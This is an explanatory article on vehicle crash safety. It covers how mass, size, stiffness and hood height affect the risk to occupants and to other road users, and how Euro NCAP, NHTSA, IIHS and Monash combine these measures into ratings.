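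Side barrier test scores can be compared across a wider range of vehicles because the same barrier strikes each one. The scores therefore include the benefit of mass. By the momentum formula, the IIHS barrier would give a 1,200 kg car a delta-v of about 37 km/h and a 2,000 kg car about 29 km/h.

NHTSA explains the pole test in the same way, saying that all vehicles experience the same force. That seems wrong, because the vehicle moves and the pole doesn't, so a heavier vehicle brings more energy to the crash, as it does in the frontal test. A better reason to compare pole-test ratings across vehicle weights is that the test represents a crash with a pole. Heavy and light cars slide into the same utility poles, whereas they seldom hit a car of exactly their own weight. Rollover ratings are similarly comparable because the test represents a crash with no other vehicle.

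### How steeply the risk rises with the mass ratio

Evans measured the effect of mass on deaths using US records of frontal crashes between two cars from 1975 to 1998. The mass ratio μ is the heavier car's mass divided by the lighter car's, and R is the number of drivers who died in the lighter cars divided by the number who died in the heavier ones. The data fit a power law:

R = μ^3.58

The sample included 15,356 unbelted drivers who died in 13,162 crashes, and the uncertainty in the exponent was only 0.05. As in double pair comparison, reckless driving has little effect on the ratio, but differences in belt use or age could distort it.

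When one car is half as heavy as the other, its driver is 12 times as likely to die as the other driver. Such mismatches made up only about 1 percent of two-car crashes in the US, but in half of all two-car crashes the masses differed by more than 20 percent, which nearly doubles the relative risk. In a crash between the 1,200 kg and 2,000 kg cars, the driver of the lighter car is 6.2 times as likely to die. NHTSA's 250-pound band allows buyers to compare a 3,400-pound car with a 3,650-pound car, but in a head-on crash between the two, the driver of the lighter one would be about 29 percent more likely to die.

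The momentum formula explains most of this. Evans gives a rule of thumb for an unbelted driver's risk of death at a given delta-v in km/h:

risk of death = (delta-v ÷ 114)^3.54

Applied to the two cars, it gives:

| | Delta-v | Unbelted driver's risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| Either car, hitting a wall at 50 km/h | 50 km/h | 5.4% |
| 1,200 kg car, hitting the 2,000 kg car | 62.5 km/h | 11.9% |
| 2,000 kg car, hitting the 1,200 kg car | 37.5 km/h | 2.0% |

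The calculated risk for the light car's driver is about 6 times that for the heavy car's driver, almost exactly the ratio implied by the death counts. Evans attributes this close agreement partly to luck, since the calculation leaves out so much about a crash. The rule also fails at very high speeds, where it gives risks above 100 percent.

The power-law exponent has changed little since 1975, even though cars have changed a great deal. In *Fleet Fatality Risk Sensitivity to Vehicle Mass/Size Change in Vehicle-to-Vehicle Crashes* (2013), Nusholtz and Shi, then at Chrysler, estimated it at 3.83 for vehicles from model years 2000 to 2007, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 3.24 to 4.34. They adjusted for belt use, driver age, vehicle type and electronic stability control. Estimates for crashes from all directions are lower, down to 2.70 in Evans's own work. *Momentum-Based Access and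 Speed Control for Improved Safety in Heterogeneous Road Networks* (2025), an engineering paper, still cites the power law when discussing roads shared by very light and very heavy vehicles.

*Updated Evaluation of Size and Mass Effects in Front-to-Front Crashes* (Eyges and Padmanaban, 2009) studied frontal collisions involving cars and light trucks and found that all vehicle factors other than weight, including the stiffness of the front, had second-order effects.

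### From relative to absolute risk

A ratio such as R can mislead. Evans imagines a redesigned car that cuts its own driver's risk by 15 percent and the other driver's by 5 percent. The driver of an old car that collides with the new one is 12 percent more likely to die than the new car's driver (0.95 ÷ 0.85), although both are safer than before.

To estimate each driver's own risk, Tolouei, Maher and Titheridge (2013), in *Vehicle Mass and Injury Risk in Two-Car Crashes*, analyzed 2,485 frontal crashes in Britain in which at least one driver died or suffered a serious injury. They used a logistic model in which the probability of such an injury rises with delta-v. Police records do not give closing speeds, so the researchers assumed that these follow a log-normal distribution whose typical value rises with the speed limit. They then chose the values that best explained how often one driver,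 the other or both had been hurt. These are the estimates for men aged 35 to 54 on a road with a 60 mph limit:

| Mass of the other car | Risk to the driver of a 1,000 kg car | Risk to the other driver |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 kg | 13.5% | 13.5% |
| 1,500 kg | 17.0% | 7.8% |
| 2,000 kg | 19.4% | 4.8% |

The first driver's car is the same in every row, but the risk rises by more than 40% as the other car gets heavier. At a mass ratio of 2, the lighter car's driver has 4 times the other driver's risk, not 12. One likely reason is that the British figures include serious injuries, which rise less steeply with delta-v than deaths do.

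The absolute percentages depend on the statistical model, because the sample contains no crashes in which both drivers escaped serious injury. The estimated effects of mass and size were similar when a different distribution of closing speeds was assumed, which is somewhat reassuring.

### Mass and size

Heavy cars are usually also large, and size protects people in a different way than mass does. A longer front has more room to crumple, so the occupants slow down over a greater distance and a longer time, although delta-v stays the same.

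One way to isolate size is to look at crashes between cars of equal mass. Each car's delta-v is then half the closing speed, whatever the two cars weigh. Yet Evans (2001), in *Causal influence of car mass and size on driver fatality risk*, found in several sets of American and German data that drivers were safer when both cars were heavier, with risk falling roughly in inverse proportion to mass. Two 1,600 kg cars would be about half as dangerous to their drivers as two 800 kg cars. Since mass cancels out of the physics here, Evans attributes the benefit to size and combines it with the power law in one equation:

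risk to driver 1 = k ÷ (m₁ + m₂) × (m₂ ÷ m₁)^1.79

The constant k sets the scale. The first part of the equation uses mass as a proxy for the size of the cars. The second part represents mass itself and is the only part that cargo changes.

To isolate the effect of mass, Evans studied 3,118 head-on crashes in which one driver had a front-seat passenger and the other was alone. After adjusting for the difference in the cars' own masses, Evans found that the passenger lowered the ratio of the accompanied driver's risk to the lone driver's by 14.5 percent. The equation predicts a 17 percent reduction for 75 kg of added mass. The observed reduction may have been smaller because the passengers wore no belts and could move separately from the car. Evans used the equation to divide the observed effect between the drivers, and estimated that a passenger lowers the accompanied driver's risk by 7.5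 percent and raises the other driver's by 8.1 percent.

*How to Make a Car Lighter and Safer* (Evans, 2004) rewrites the equation in terms of length. It starts with two cars that each weigh 1,400 kg and are 4.8 meters long, then changes one of them:

| Change to the first car | Risk to its driver | Risk to the other driver |
|---|---|---|
| 75 kg of cargo | −8.9% | +9.8% |
| 20 cm longer | −5.0% | −5.0% |
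| 20 cm longer and 38 kg lighter | −0.2% | −9.6% |

Evans compares extra length to a mattress on the front of the car. In a collision, the mattress is between the two cars, so it cushions both drivers equally. Extra mass, by contrast, mostly shifts risk from the driver of the heavier car to the driver of the lighter one.

The evidence that size matters separately from mass is less settled than the evidence for mass. In *Effects of Vehicle Mass and Other Parameters on Driver Relative Fatality Risk*, Shi and Nusholtz (2013) found that wheelbase, the distance between the axles, had no significant effect once they accounted for the mass ratio. But they compared one driver's risk with the other's. If extra length helps both drivers equally, as Evans argues, its effect cancels out, so their result doesn't count against the mattress theory.

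Tolouei and colleagues found that, for two 1,000 kg cars on a 60 mph road, enlarging one car's footprint (length times width) from 6 to 8 square meters reduced its driver's risk from 14.5 to 11.9 percent. The other driver's risk stayed at 14.5 percent because the model assumed that a car's size affects only its own driver. Evans's equation instead assumes that both drivers benefit equally. Both studies suggest that size protects the car's own driver, but neither directly measured its effect on the other driver.

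If every car became a fifth lighter but stayed the same size, the mass ratios between cars would not change, and neither would delta-v in any collision between two cars at given speeds. Tolouei and colleagues therefore expect no extra casualties in such crashes. Lighter cars might still do worse against objects that bend or break, because a heavy car can push through them more easily.

### Where mass belongs

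Mass does not fit neatly into either crashworthiness or crash avoidance. A load of bricks in the trunk reduces the driver's risk in a collision, if the bricks stay in place, so in crash data they count toward crashworthiness. But the bricks are not a protective design, and their weight does not make the car or its driver better at avoiding a crash.

Mass may also be related to how often cars crash. Wenzel (2016), in *Effect of Accounting for Crash Severity on the Relationship between Mass Reduction*, used police reports from 13 US states to study crashes per mile and casualties per crash separately. Among lighter cars, each 100-pound reduction in mass was associated with about 2 percent more crashes per mile, but only 0.2 percent more casualties per crash. Among heavier cars, it was associated with 1.3 percent more crashes per mile and 1 percent fewer casualties per crash. Wenzel had expected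 the opposite, because lighter cars should brake and handle better but protect their occupants less. Leaving out minor crashes changed the results little. Wenzel suspects they reflect unmeasured differences between drivers or vehicles, or biases in what police record.

The study counted casualties among everyone involved in a crash, including people in the other vehicle, which helps explain the small effects on casualties per crash. Evans's equation implies that adding mass to one of two similar cars lowers its driver's risk and raises the other driver's by about the same amount. The higher crash rate of lighter cars is harder to explain, but it may reflect who drives them.

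The risk of injury given a crash depends on the other vehicle's mass as well as on the car itself. Suppose the 1,200 kg car has only head-on crashes at 50 km/h, and every opponent weighs either 1,200 or 2,000 kg. By Evans's rule of thumb, its unbelted driver's risk of death per crash is 7.0 percent if a quarter of the opponents are heavy and 10.3 percent if three quarters are. A car could therefore appear to become less crashworthy over the years simply because other people bought heavier vehicles.

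A laboratory can crash every car into the same object, but it has to choose that object. Hitting a fixed wall simulates a head-on crash with an identical car traveling at the same speed. For its side test, IIHS originally used a 3,300-pound barrier, then switched to a 4,200-pound one in 2021 because vehicles on the road had become heavier.

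## Harm to people outside the vehicle

The barrier in a side-impact test represents the other vehicle in a crash. Any car can also strike another, and a good score for protecting its own occupants doesn't measure how much it would harm the people in the car it hits.

*Aggressivity* is the harm a vehicle does to people outside it when it crashes, including the occupants of the other vehicle. *Compatibility* is how evenly two vehicles protect their occupants when they collide. It depends on the mass, stiffness and geometry of both vehicles, so a large pickup may be compatible with another large pickup but not with a small car.

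Most crash tests do not measure harm to people outside the vehicle. In the usual offset test, a car hits a fixed block of crushable honeycomb. *Off-set Test Procedures*, a report from a European research project on compatibility, notes that this test assesses only how well the car protects its own occupants. Road data suggest that the omission matters. Monash University Accident Research Centre's *Ratings & fleet analysis* describes a study of nearly 102,000 drivers in tow-away crashes and nearly 22,000 injured pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. In that study, good protection for a model's own driver did not necessarily mean little harm to others.

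### Mass, stiffness and height

A vehicle can be aggressive because it is heavy. In a collision the lighter vehicle has the larger delta-v, so adding mass moves risk from one driver to the other. Economists have estimated that an extra 1,000 pounds can raise the risk of death in the opposing vehicle by up to 46 or 47 percent, according to a review of earlier work by Duong and Scott (2025), in *Do Weight-Neutral Safety Ratings Curb the Vehicle Arms Race?*

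Stiffness can matter even when two cars weigh the same. Suppose two 1,500 kg cars collide head-on at 50 km/h each, so that each has 145 kilojoules of kinetic energy. Car A's front crushes at a steady force of 240 kilonewtons and car B's at 360. Against a wall, A would stop in 60 cm and B in 40 cm, and both might score well. When they hit each other, the forces on the two fronts are equal, so A's front crumples and B's hardly does. By the time A has used up its 60 cm of crush space, it has absorbed only half of the combined energy. B's front then crumples and absorbs the rest if A's passenger compartment can withstand more than 360 kilonewtons; otherwise, A's compartment caves in.

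B's stiff front has therefore protected B's driver and made the crash worse for A's. The example probably exaggerates how much stiffness matters in real crashes, since Eyges and Padmanaban found that its effect was small compared with weight's.

Height is the third source of aggressivity. A crumple zone absorbs energy only if the other vehicle pushes on it, and for many years the energy-absorbing structures of SUVs and pickups did not line up with those of cars. IIHS's *Supersizing vehicles offers minimal safety benefits* (2025) explains that an SUV or pickup would bypass the car's crumple zone and ride up over its hood. This could happen even to a car that did very well against a barrier at the right height.

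Automakers fixed much of this mismatch through a voluntary agreement that IIHS helped broker. Beginning in 2009, they changed the front ends of SUVs and pickups to line up better with cars. Moving a structure does not make the vehicle lighter or weaker, so this change could help people in cars without an obvious added risk to people in SUVs.

### What another 500 pounds does

Monfort, in *Crash incompatibility between cars, SUVs, and pickups in 2017-2022*, measured how aggressivity has changed since then. The study took US records of crashes between two vehicles, each one to four years old, in which at least one driver died. It compared 2011–16, when some of the SUVs and pickups still had the old front ends, with 2017–22. This table gives the death rate among drivers of cars that collided with each type of vehicle, relative to the rate in collisions with another car:

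| Vehicle that collided with the car | 2011–16 | 2017–22 |
|---|---|---|
| SUV over 5,000 pounds | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Pickup | 2.5 | 1.9 |

The excess risk from heavy SUVs fell from 90 percent to 20 percent, while pickups remained nearly twice as deadly as cars. IIHS attributes the decline to the new front ends, along with stronger car structures and more side airbags. Changes in weight also contributed. The average car became slightly heavier, and the share of SUVs over 5,000 pounds fell from nearly 11 percent to 7.4 percent, but the share of pickups over 4,000 pounds rose from 91 to 97 percent. The study cannot isolate the effect of the agreement because all of these factors changed together.

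Monfort also estimated what happens when a vehicle gains 500 pounds. The average vehicle in the study weighed about 4,000 pounds, so the results are split at that weight. The figures are changes in driver deaths per million registered vehicle years, where one vehicle registered for one year counts as one:

| 500 pounds added to | Deaths among its own drivers | Deaths among drivers of cars it hits |
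|---|---|---|
| Car under 4,000 pounds | 17 fewer | Up to 1 more |
| SUV under 4,000 pounds | 13 fewer | 1 more |
| Pickup under 4,000 pounds | Up to 1 fewer | 4 more |
| Car over 4,000 pounds | 2 more | 2 more |
| SUV over 4,000 pounds | Up to 1 more | 2 more |
| Pickup over 4,000 pounds | Up to 1 fewer | 7 more |

On balance, the extra weight prevents about 16 deaths when added to a light car and causes about 6 when added to a heavy pickup. Monfort explains that 4,000 pounds matters only because it is the average weight. A vehicle heavier than average will mostly hit lighter vehicles, so its driver already has the advantage.

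The physics does not predict this leveling-off. By the momentum formula and Evans's rule of thumb, a driver who switches from a 4,000-pound vehicle to a 4,500-pound one should have a 19 percent lower risk of death in a head-on crash with a 4,000-pound vehicle. But if only 5 drivers per million die in such vehicles, a 19 percent reduction saves only about one driver per million. Better airbags and structures have probably reduced the absolute advantage of weight without eliminating it.

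Rates per registered vehicle also depend on how often people crash and how fast they are going. This may explain the odd result that heavier cars had more deaths among their own drivers, if many of the heaviest cars are also powerful. Speed could also affect the pickup figures, since people may drive pickups more on fast rural roads.

### Euro NCAP's compatibility penalty

Road data can reveal an aggressive design only after it has hurt people. In 2020 Euro NCAP became the first consumer rating program to test for compatibility, by replacing the fixed block in its offset test with a moving one. The car and a 1,400 kg trolley approach each other at 50 km/h, and half the car's width hits a crushable barrier on the front of the trolley. Dummies in the car measure occupant protection as before, but Euro NCAP now also examines what the car did to the trolley. Ellway (2020), in *Compatibility Assessment*,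 describes three measures:

- **Evenness.** Technicians scan the crushed barrier at 1,400 points and calculate the standard deviation of the depths in the area that counts. A broad, flat front leaves an even dent, while a stiff beam punches a hole.
- **Load on the other occupant.** A computer takes the trolley's recorded deceleration and imagines an occupant who moves freely for 65 mm and is then restrained over the next 235 mm. The Occupant Load Criterion is the steady deceleration that this occupant would need, in g.
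- **Bottoming out.** The car has used up the barrier if it pushes a patch at least 40 mm square in by 630 mm or more.

Under the rules that applied from 2023, the first two measures combine on sliding scales that amount to

penalty = 2s + 2r + 4sr

In the formula, s rises from 0 to 1 as the standard deviation increases from 50 to 150 mm, and r rises from 0 to 1 as the load increases from 25 to 40 g. Bottoming out the barrier adds 2 points, and the total penalty cannot exceed 8. In one of Ellway's examples, a car has a standard deviation of 100 mm and a load of 27.2 g, and it bottoms out the barrier. The formula gives 1.6 points, and bottoming out brings the penalty to 3.6, which is subtracted from a test score of up to 16.

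Because every car hits the same trolley, the penalty partly reflects the car's mass. By the momentum formula, a 1,000 kg car would change the trolley's velocity by about 42 km/h and a 2,000 kg car by about 59 km/h. Design still makes a large difference. In *Euro NCAP Mobile Progressive Deformable Barrier Testing*, Ellway, van Ratingen and colleagues reviewed 81 tests from 2020 to 2022 and found that a 2,480 kg car left a fairly even dent, with a standard deviation of 89 mm. A lighter car, at 2,173 kg, bottomed out the barrier and left a dent with a standard deviation of 172 mm.

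Only one of the 81 vehicles, a very small car weighing 990 kg, received no penalty. The average penalty was 1.83 points, at a time when Euro NCAP was halving all penalties to give manufacturers time to adapt. The measure is somewhat noisy. When the working group tested the same model five times with barriers from three suppliers, the penalty ranged from 2.0 to 2.7 points on the halved scale, although the cars' bumper beams also broke differently from test to test.

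The new test did not noticeably change the distribution of star ratings in those years, so manufacturers had little to lose by ignoring it. The full 8-point penalty, which Euro NCAP had planned from the start, took effect in 2023. Ellway and colleagues argue that without it manufacturers might develop compatible front ends slowly or not at all. Euro NCAP is stricter still with commercial vans, for which its *Crash Protection* protocol (2025) gives compatibility half of the 40 points for frontal impact.

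### The total secondary safety index

Monash University researchers measure a vehicle's aggressivity in road crashes the same way they measure crashworthiness, but for people outside the vehicle. They multiply the chance that a crash injures one of these people by the chance that the injury is fatal or puts that person in hospital. The ratings originally covered only drivers of other cars, and the researchers later added pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

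Newstead, Watson and Cameron (2007), in *An Index for Total Secondary Safety of Light Passenger Vehicles*, combined aggressivity with crashworthiness in a single figure. A Finnish group had simply added the two together, which gives them equal weight. The Monash group objected that their importance depends on the kinds of crash a vehicle actually has. An early version of its index weighted four kinds of crash by how common they were in New South Wales:

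| Crash | Share of crashes | Whose injury counts |
|---|---|---|
| Two light vehicles | 45.3% | Both drivers |
| One light vehicle alone | 28.9% | Its driver |
| Light vehicle and truck or bus | 16.0% | The light vehicle's driver |
| Light vehicle and pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | 9.7% | The person outside |

The 2007 index instead estimates the risk to all these people together, using regressions that adjust for crash type, age, sex and speed limit. It covers 357 models and distinguishes 139 of them from the average. The index follows crashworthiness more closely than it follows aggressivity, because a vehicle's own driver is at risk in more kinds of crash than people outside it are.

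The index avoids a flaw in the Folksam method. In the earlier example, that flaw made model Q look safer than model P only because Q injured more drivers of other cars. When both drivers are counted, the risk of injury is 10 percent in P's crashes and 13 percent in Q's.

Monash's current buyers' guide, How Safe Is Your Car's *Used Car Safety Ratings 2025* (2025), shows the components separately beside an overall rating that also counts crash avoidance equipment. All scores are out of five:

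| | Driver | Other road users | Crash avoidance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota HiLux pickup, 2015–19 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Kia Carnival minivan, 2014–20 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Mazda 3, 2003–09 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Mazda CX-5, 2017–23 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The HiLux protects its driver better than the old Mazda 3 and has better crash avoidance equipment, but it gets two fewer stars overall. A vehicle can do well on everything, as the CX-5 does. The Carnival has the same three scores as the HiLux but three more stars overall, presumably because a one-star score for other road users covers a wide range of risks. Pickups as a group did badly. According to RACV, an Australian motoring club, 70 percent of popular four-wheel-drive models got one or two stars and none got five.

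### Hitting a pedestrian

Pedestrians have no crumple zone to protect them, and crashes between a vehicle and a pedestrian are far more often fatal than crashes between vehicles. NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program Final Decision Notice* (2024) estimates that 53 in 1,000 pedestrian crashes kill the pedestrian, while 2.6 in 1,000 crashes between vehicles kill someone. From 2001 to 2021, annual deaths among occupants of US passenger vehicles fell from 32,043 to 26,325, but pedestrian deaths rose from 4,901 to 7,388. NHTSA's *Pedestrian Safety* reports 7,080 pedestrian deaths in 2024.

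A vehicle's mass matters much less when it hits a pedestrian than when it hits another car. By the momentum formula, a 75 kg pedestrian takes on about 95 percent of the speed of a 1,500 kg car and 98 percent of the speed of a 3,000 kg one. This fits Wadud's finding that injuries from electric cars were no more severe than those from lighter combustion cars. The shape and stiffness of the vehicle's front end matter more, and the laboratory tests examine these.

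NHTSA adopted most of its pedestrian test method from Euro NCAP. The test represents a car hitting a pedestrian from the side at 40 km/h (25 mph), but it uses separate head and leg forms instead of a whole dummy. Technicians mark the hood and windshield with a 100 mm grid and launch headforms at points on it, child-size near the front and adult-size farther back. Legforms hit the bumper and the front edge of the hood.

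| Device | Speed | Full marks at or below | No marks at or above | Points available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child and adult headforms | 40 km/h | HIC 650 | HIC 1,700 | 18 |
| Upper legform | 20–33 km/h | 5,000 N force, 285 Nm bending | 6,000 N, 350 Nm | 9 |
| Lower legform | 40 km/h | 282 Nm shin bending, 19 mm knee ligament stretch | 340 Nm, 22 mm | 9 |

If NHTSA's formula for occupants' heads also holds for pedestrians, a HIC of 650 means about a 9 percent risk of serious head injury, and 1,700 means about 49 percent. A vehicle needs 21.6 of the 36 points to pass. Manufacturers submit their own results, and NHTSA checks some vehicles by repeating the leg tests and 10 of the head impacts.

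Vehicles score better in these tests if the hood gives way under a head and there is some space above the engine. The tests are less informative about how a tall front affects the whole body. NHTSA does not run the lower-leg test if the bottom of the bumper is more than 500 mm above the ground, and firing a headform at a hood does not show whether a pedestrian would fall under a wheel. *Relevant vehicle front-end components for pedestrian laboratory testing* (2026) used ten years of Michigan crashes to examine which parts of tall vehicles the tests should cover.

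### Tall hoods

A sedan's hood is usually less than 30 inches high, but the average new pickup's is about 45 inches, according to Carscoops' *The Average New Truck Hood Can Floor Anyone Under 5-Foot-6* (2026). A low hood hits an adult below the center of gravity, so the person rolls onto it. A tall one hits the chest and pushes the person down onto the road, where the vehicle may run over them.

The shape of a vehicle's front affects the danger to pedestrians, as does its height. IIHS studied nearly 18,000 crashes between one vehicle and one pedestrian. Streetsblog USA's *SUVs Kill Pedestrians, But So Do Blunt-Fronted Sedans, Study Says* (2023) reports that even low vehicles were 26 percent more likely to kill the pedestrian if their fronts were blunt. In NPR's *Taller vehicles are more dangerous to pedestrians, even at low speeds*, IIHS researcher Jessica Cicchino says that the risk of serious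 injury rose much faster with speed for taller vehicles.

Estimates of the total harm vary widely. The New York Times' *The deadly rise of giant trucks and SUVs* concluded that 200 to 400 fewer pedestrians a year would have died if vehicles had stayed about the same size over the past 25 years. That is about 10 percent of the recent increase in deaths, so most of the increase must have other causes. Streetsblog USA's *Study* (2024) reports an estimate by University of Hawaii researchers that capping hoods at the height of a modest crossover would prevent nearly 18 percent of pedestrian deaths. That would be almost 1,300 of the 7,080 deaths in 2024. The two estimates address different changes, since a cap would also lower trucks that were already tall 25 years ago, but this may not explain the whole gap.

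The New York Times estimate also includes a crash-avoidance effect, because larger vehicles tend to have larger areas that the driver can't see. In the newspaper's measurements, the Chevrolet Silverado's blind zone nearly doubled over two decades, and the Ford F-150's grew by about 25 percent. Carscoops traces part of the problem to a 2009 federal crashworthiness rule that required stronger roofs. Many automakers responded with thicker pillars beside the windshield, which protect occupants in a rollover but hide pedestrians from the driver, so the rule may have made some crashes more likely.

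Cameras and automatic braking can partly make up for poor visibility, as automakers argue, but pedestrian detection has worked worst in the dark, when most pedestrian deaths happen.

### Pedestrian rules

The United Nations has a Global Technical Regulation on pedestrian protection that serves as a model for national rules. The European Union and many other countries require new cars to pass head and leg tests. In 2024 NHTSA proposed a US standard based on the UN model. It would cover passenger vehicles up to 10,000 pounds and would test only head impacts on the hood.

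NHTSA planned to start the American ratings test with 2026 models but postponed it by a year, partly because the agency was late in publishing the test procedures, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Delays Implementing Updates to the Five-Star Safety Ratings Program (NCAP)*. The first results came out on September 18, 2026. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Releases First-Ever Pedestrian Safety Test Results* lists 102 models from 10 manufacturers as having passed. Manufacturers choose whether to submit results, so the list doesn't show what share of new vehicles would pass. Each model's page shows the result in a box, separate from the star ratings.

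### Should a buyer's rating count harm to others?

A person choosing a car usually wants to know how safe it is for the people inside, which is its private safety. Its social safety also includes the harm it does to everyone else, so the safest car by one measure may not be the safest by the other.

The economist Michelle White described the result in 2004 as an arms race. The mass part of Evans's equation illustrates it. Suppose two people each choose a vehicle of 1,500 or 2,000 kg and then collide head-on. The table gives the first driver's risk of death, relative to a crash between two 1,500 kg vehicles:

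| First driver's choice | Other driver has 1,500 kg | Other driver has 2,000 kg |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 kg | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| 2,000 kg | 0.60 | 1.00 |

The heavier vehicle cuts the first driver's risk by 40 percent, whatever the other driver chooses. If both choose heavier vehicles for this reason, their risk is the same as before, but their vehicles cost more to buy and run. Extra length might protect them both, but anyone still driving a light car is worse off.

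Newstead and colleagues argue for a combined index because, if most buyers look only at their own protection, the vehicle fleet as a whole may end up more dangerous than necessary. They accept that separate scores let buyers decide how much weight to give other people's safety.

CarsGuide, an Australian motoring site, called the inclusion of aggressivity "social engineering". The objection has some merit, because a buyer who takes the HiLux's two stars as a measure of personal protection will be misled. Publishing the driver's score beside the overall one, as the Monash guide does, largely solves this problem. A rating that omits harm to others isn't neutral either, because it rewards manufacturers for protecting occupants even when doing so increases the harm to other people.

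Duong and Scott question whether ratings should tell buyers everything about their own safety. Frontal ratings leave out the advantage of weight. Using Texas vehicle sales from 2014 to 2019 and the yearly changes in IIHS's award criteria, they estimated how much an IIHS safety award raises demand. They then used crash records to calculate what would happen if the award took account of weight. For every 100 pounds added to the average vehicle on the road, buyers would choose vehicles about 7 pounds heavier. New vehicles would be permanently heavier than the rest, with an immediate cost of up to $215 million in traffic deaths.

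A response of 7 pounds in 100 is a fairly weak arms race, since buyers would respond to those 7 pounds by adding only another half pound. The estimate also comes from one state and assumes that the IIHS award is the only safety information buyers notice. Still, it is a reason for caution about including vehicle weight in a rating that counts only the buyer's risk.

Monfort's results suggest that the conflict is narrower than the arms race implies. IIHS's *A guide for new and used vehicle buyers* advises against very small, light vehicles. Below 4,000 pounds, this advice is good for society as well as the buyer, at least for cars and SUVs, because added weight saves many more of their own drivers than it kills in other cars. Above 4,000 pounds, more weight gives buyers almost no extra protection. Many buyers may not know this, and a rating that showed it could discourage them from choosing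 the heaviest vehicles without appealing to altruism.

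## Combining the dimensions into one star rating

A program that measures crash avoidance, crashworthiness and harm to others has to decide whether a good result in one can make up for a bad result in another. Euro NCAP allows little of this, because a car's weakest area determines its stars. NHTSA bases its stars on crashes and rollovers and reports driver-assistance systems separately. IIHS gives awards to vehicles that do well in every test on a list that includes automatic braking.

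### Euro NCAP's scheme from 2009 to 2025

Until the end of 2025, Euro NCAP scored cars in four areas. Three grouped tests by the people at risk: adult occupants, child occupants, and vulnerable road users such as pedestrians and cyclists. The fourth, Safety Assist, covered technology such as automatic braking, lane keeping and seat belt reminders, according to The Car Expert's *Euro NCAP sets new safety standards for 2026*. The score for vulnerable road users combined crashworthiness with crash avoidance. A soft hood and automatic braking for pedestrians both raised it, so one could partly make up for the other.

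Euro NCAP's *Assessment Protocol* (2021) gives the adult box a weight of 40 percent and the other three 20 percent each, but Euro NCAP used the weighted average only to rank the best cars of the year. The stars depended on a minimum score in each box. In 2023 and 2024, a car needed at least 80 percent in both occupant boxes and 70 percent in the other two for five stars, and the minimum in every box fell by 10 percentage points for each star below that. Euro NCAP reasoned that a car with one poor score does not provide good all-round protection, and that its star rating should reflect this.

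Two cars from the tests that Euro NCAP published in November 2025 show the effect:

| | Adult occupants | Child occupants | Vulnerable road users | Safety Assist | Weighted average | Stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW 2 Series Gran Coupé | 78% | 86% | 85% | 80% | 81.4% | 4 |
| Audi A3 | 86% | 81% | 76% | 74% | 80.6% | 5 |

The BMW scored higher than the Audi in three of the four assessment areas and on the weighted average. Euro NCAP said the BMW received four stars because its adult occupant score was 2 points below the minimum for five.

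### The four stages since 2026

In 2026 Euro NCAP replaced the boxes with four stages, based on the phases in Haddon's matrix. Euro NCAP (2025) called this the largest revision since the overall rating began. Each stage has 100 points, which Euro NCAP's *Overall Assessment Protocol* (2026) divides as follows:

| Stage | Points | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Driving | Monitoring of occupants, such as seat belt reminders (30); keeping the driver engaged (30); help with speed and steering (40) | 20% |
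| Crash Avoidance | Frontal collisions (60); drifting out of lane (20); low-speed collisions (20) | 20% |
| Crash Protection | Frontal impact (40); side impact (35); rear impact (5); impacts with pedestrians and cyclists (20) | 50% |
| Post-Crash Safety | Information for rescuers (40); emergency calls and braking after a crash (25); getting people out (35) | 10% |

As before, the weights matter only for the annual "Best in Class" ranking.

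The stages come closer than the old boxes to separating crash avoidance from crashworthiness, but they still mix the two in places. Seat belt reminders count toward Safe Driving, although a belt protects people during a crash. The same stage rewards sensors that detect a child left in a parked car, where the danger is heat, not a crash. Post-Crash Safety includes 5 points for a brake that helps prevent a second collision.

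Crash Protection also combines occupant protection with aggressivity toward pedestrians and cyclists. To score 80 percent, a car with all 20 points for pedestrian and cyclist impacts needs 60 of the 80 points for occupant protection, while a car with 10 of the 20 needs 70. Two cars with the same percentage in this stage can therefore differ in how well they protect their occupants.

Euro NCAP calls the minimum scores *balance thresholds*. From 2028 they will be the same in every stage, but they start lower in Safe Driving and Crash Avoidance to give manufacturers time to adapt:

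| Stars | Safe Driving: 2026, 2027, 2028 | Crash Avoidance: 2026, 2027, 2028 | Crash Protection and Post-Crash Safety: all years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60, 70, 80 | 70, 80, 80 | 80 |
| 4 | 50, 60, 70 | 60, 70, 70 | 70 |
| 3 | 40, 50, 60 | 50, 60, 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 30, 40, 50 | 40, 50, 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 20, 30, 40 | 30, 40, 40 | 40 |

An unchanged car can therefore qualify for fewer stars from one year to the next. iMagazine's *Testy Euro NCAP* (2026), a Polish report on the November 2026 results, gives the electric Škoda Peaq's scores as 65, 78, 94 and 92 percent. Its 94 percent for Crash Protection was the highest under the 2026 rules so far, and the car got five stars. The same scores would get it four stars in 2027, because it would be 5 points short in Safe Driving. The Mercedes-Benz GLE, with 74 percent in Safe Driving and 87 percent in Crash Avoidance, already meets the 2027 requirements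 for five.

Each rating carries the year it applies to. If the tests have not changed and a car also meets the next year's thresholds for the same number of stars, Euro NCAP updates the year automatically. A buyer comparing two five-star cars should check the year, since five stars in 2026 is a lower standard than five stars in 2028.

### Two cars, an average and a minimum

Here are two invented cars under the 2026 thresholds:

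| | Safe Driving | Crash Avoidance | Crash Protection | Post-Crash Safety | Weighted average | Stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car A | 95 | 98 | 68 | 90 | 81.6 | 4 |
| Car B | 62 | 72 | 81 | 82 | 75.5 | 5 |

Car A is far better at preventing crashes, and its average is 6.1 points higher. But its 68 for Crash Protection would earn only three stars. Euro NCAP lets a car transfer a few surplus points between neighboring stages, so car A can use 2 of its Crash Avoidance points to reach 70 and get four stars. It can't get five stars, because it would need 12 points and the transfer limit is 5. Car B is mediocre at helping its driver avoid crashes, but it clears every threshold, most of them by only 1 or 2 points.

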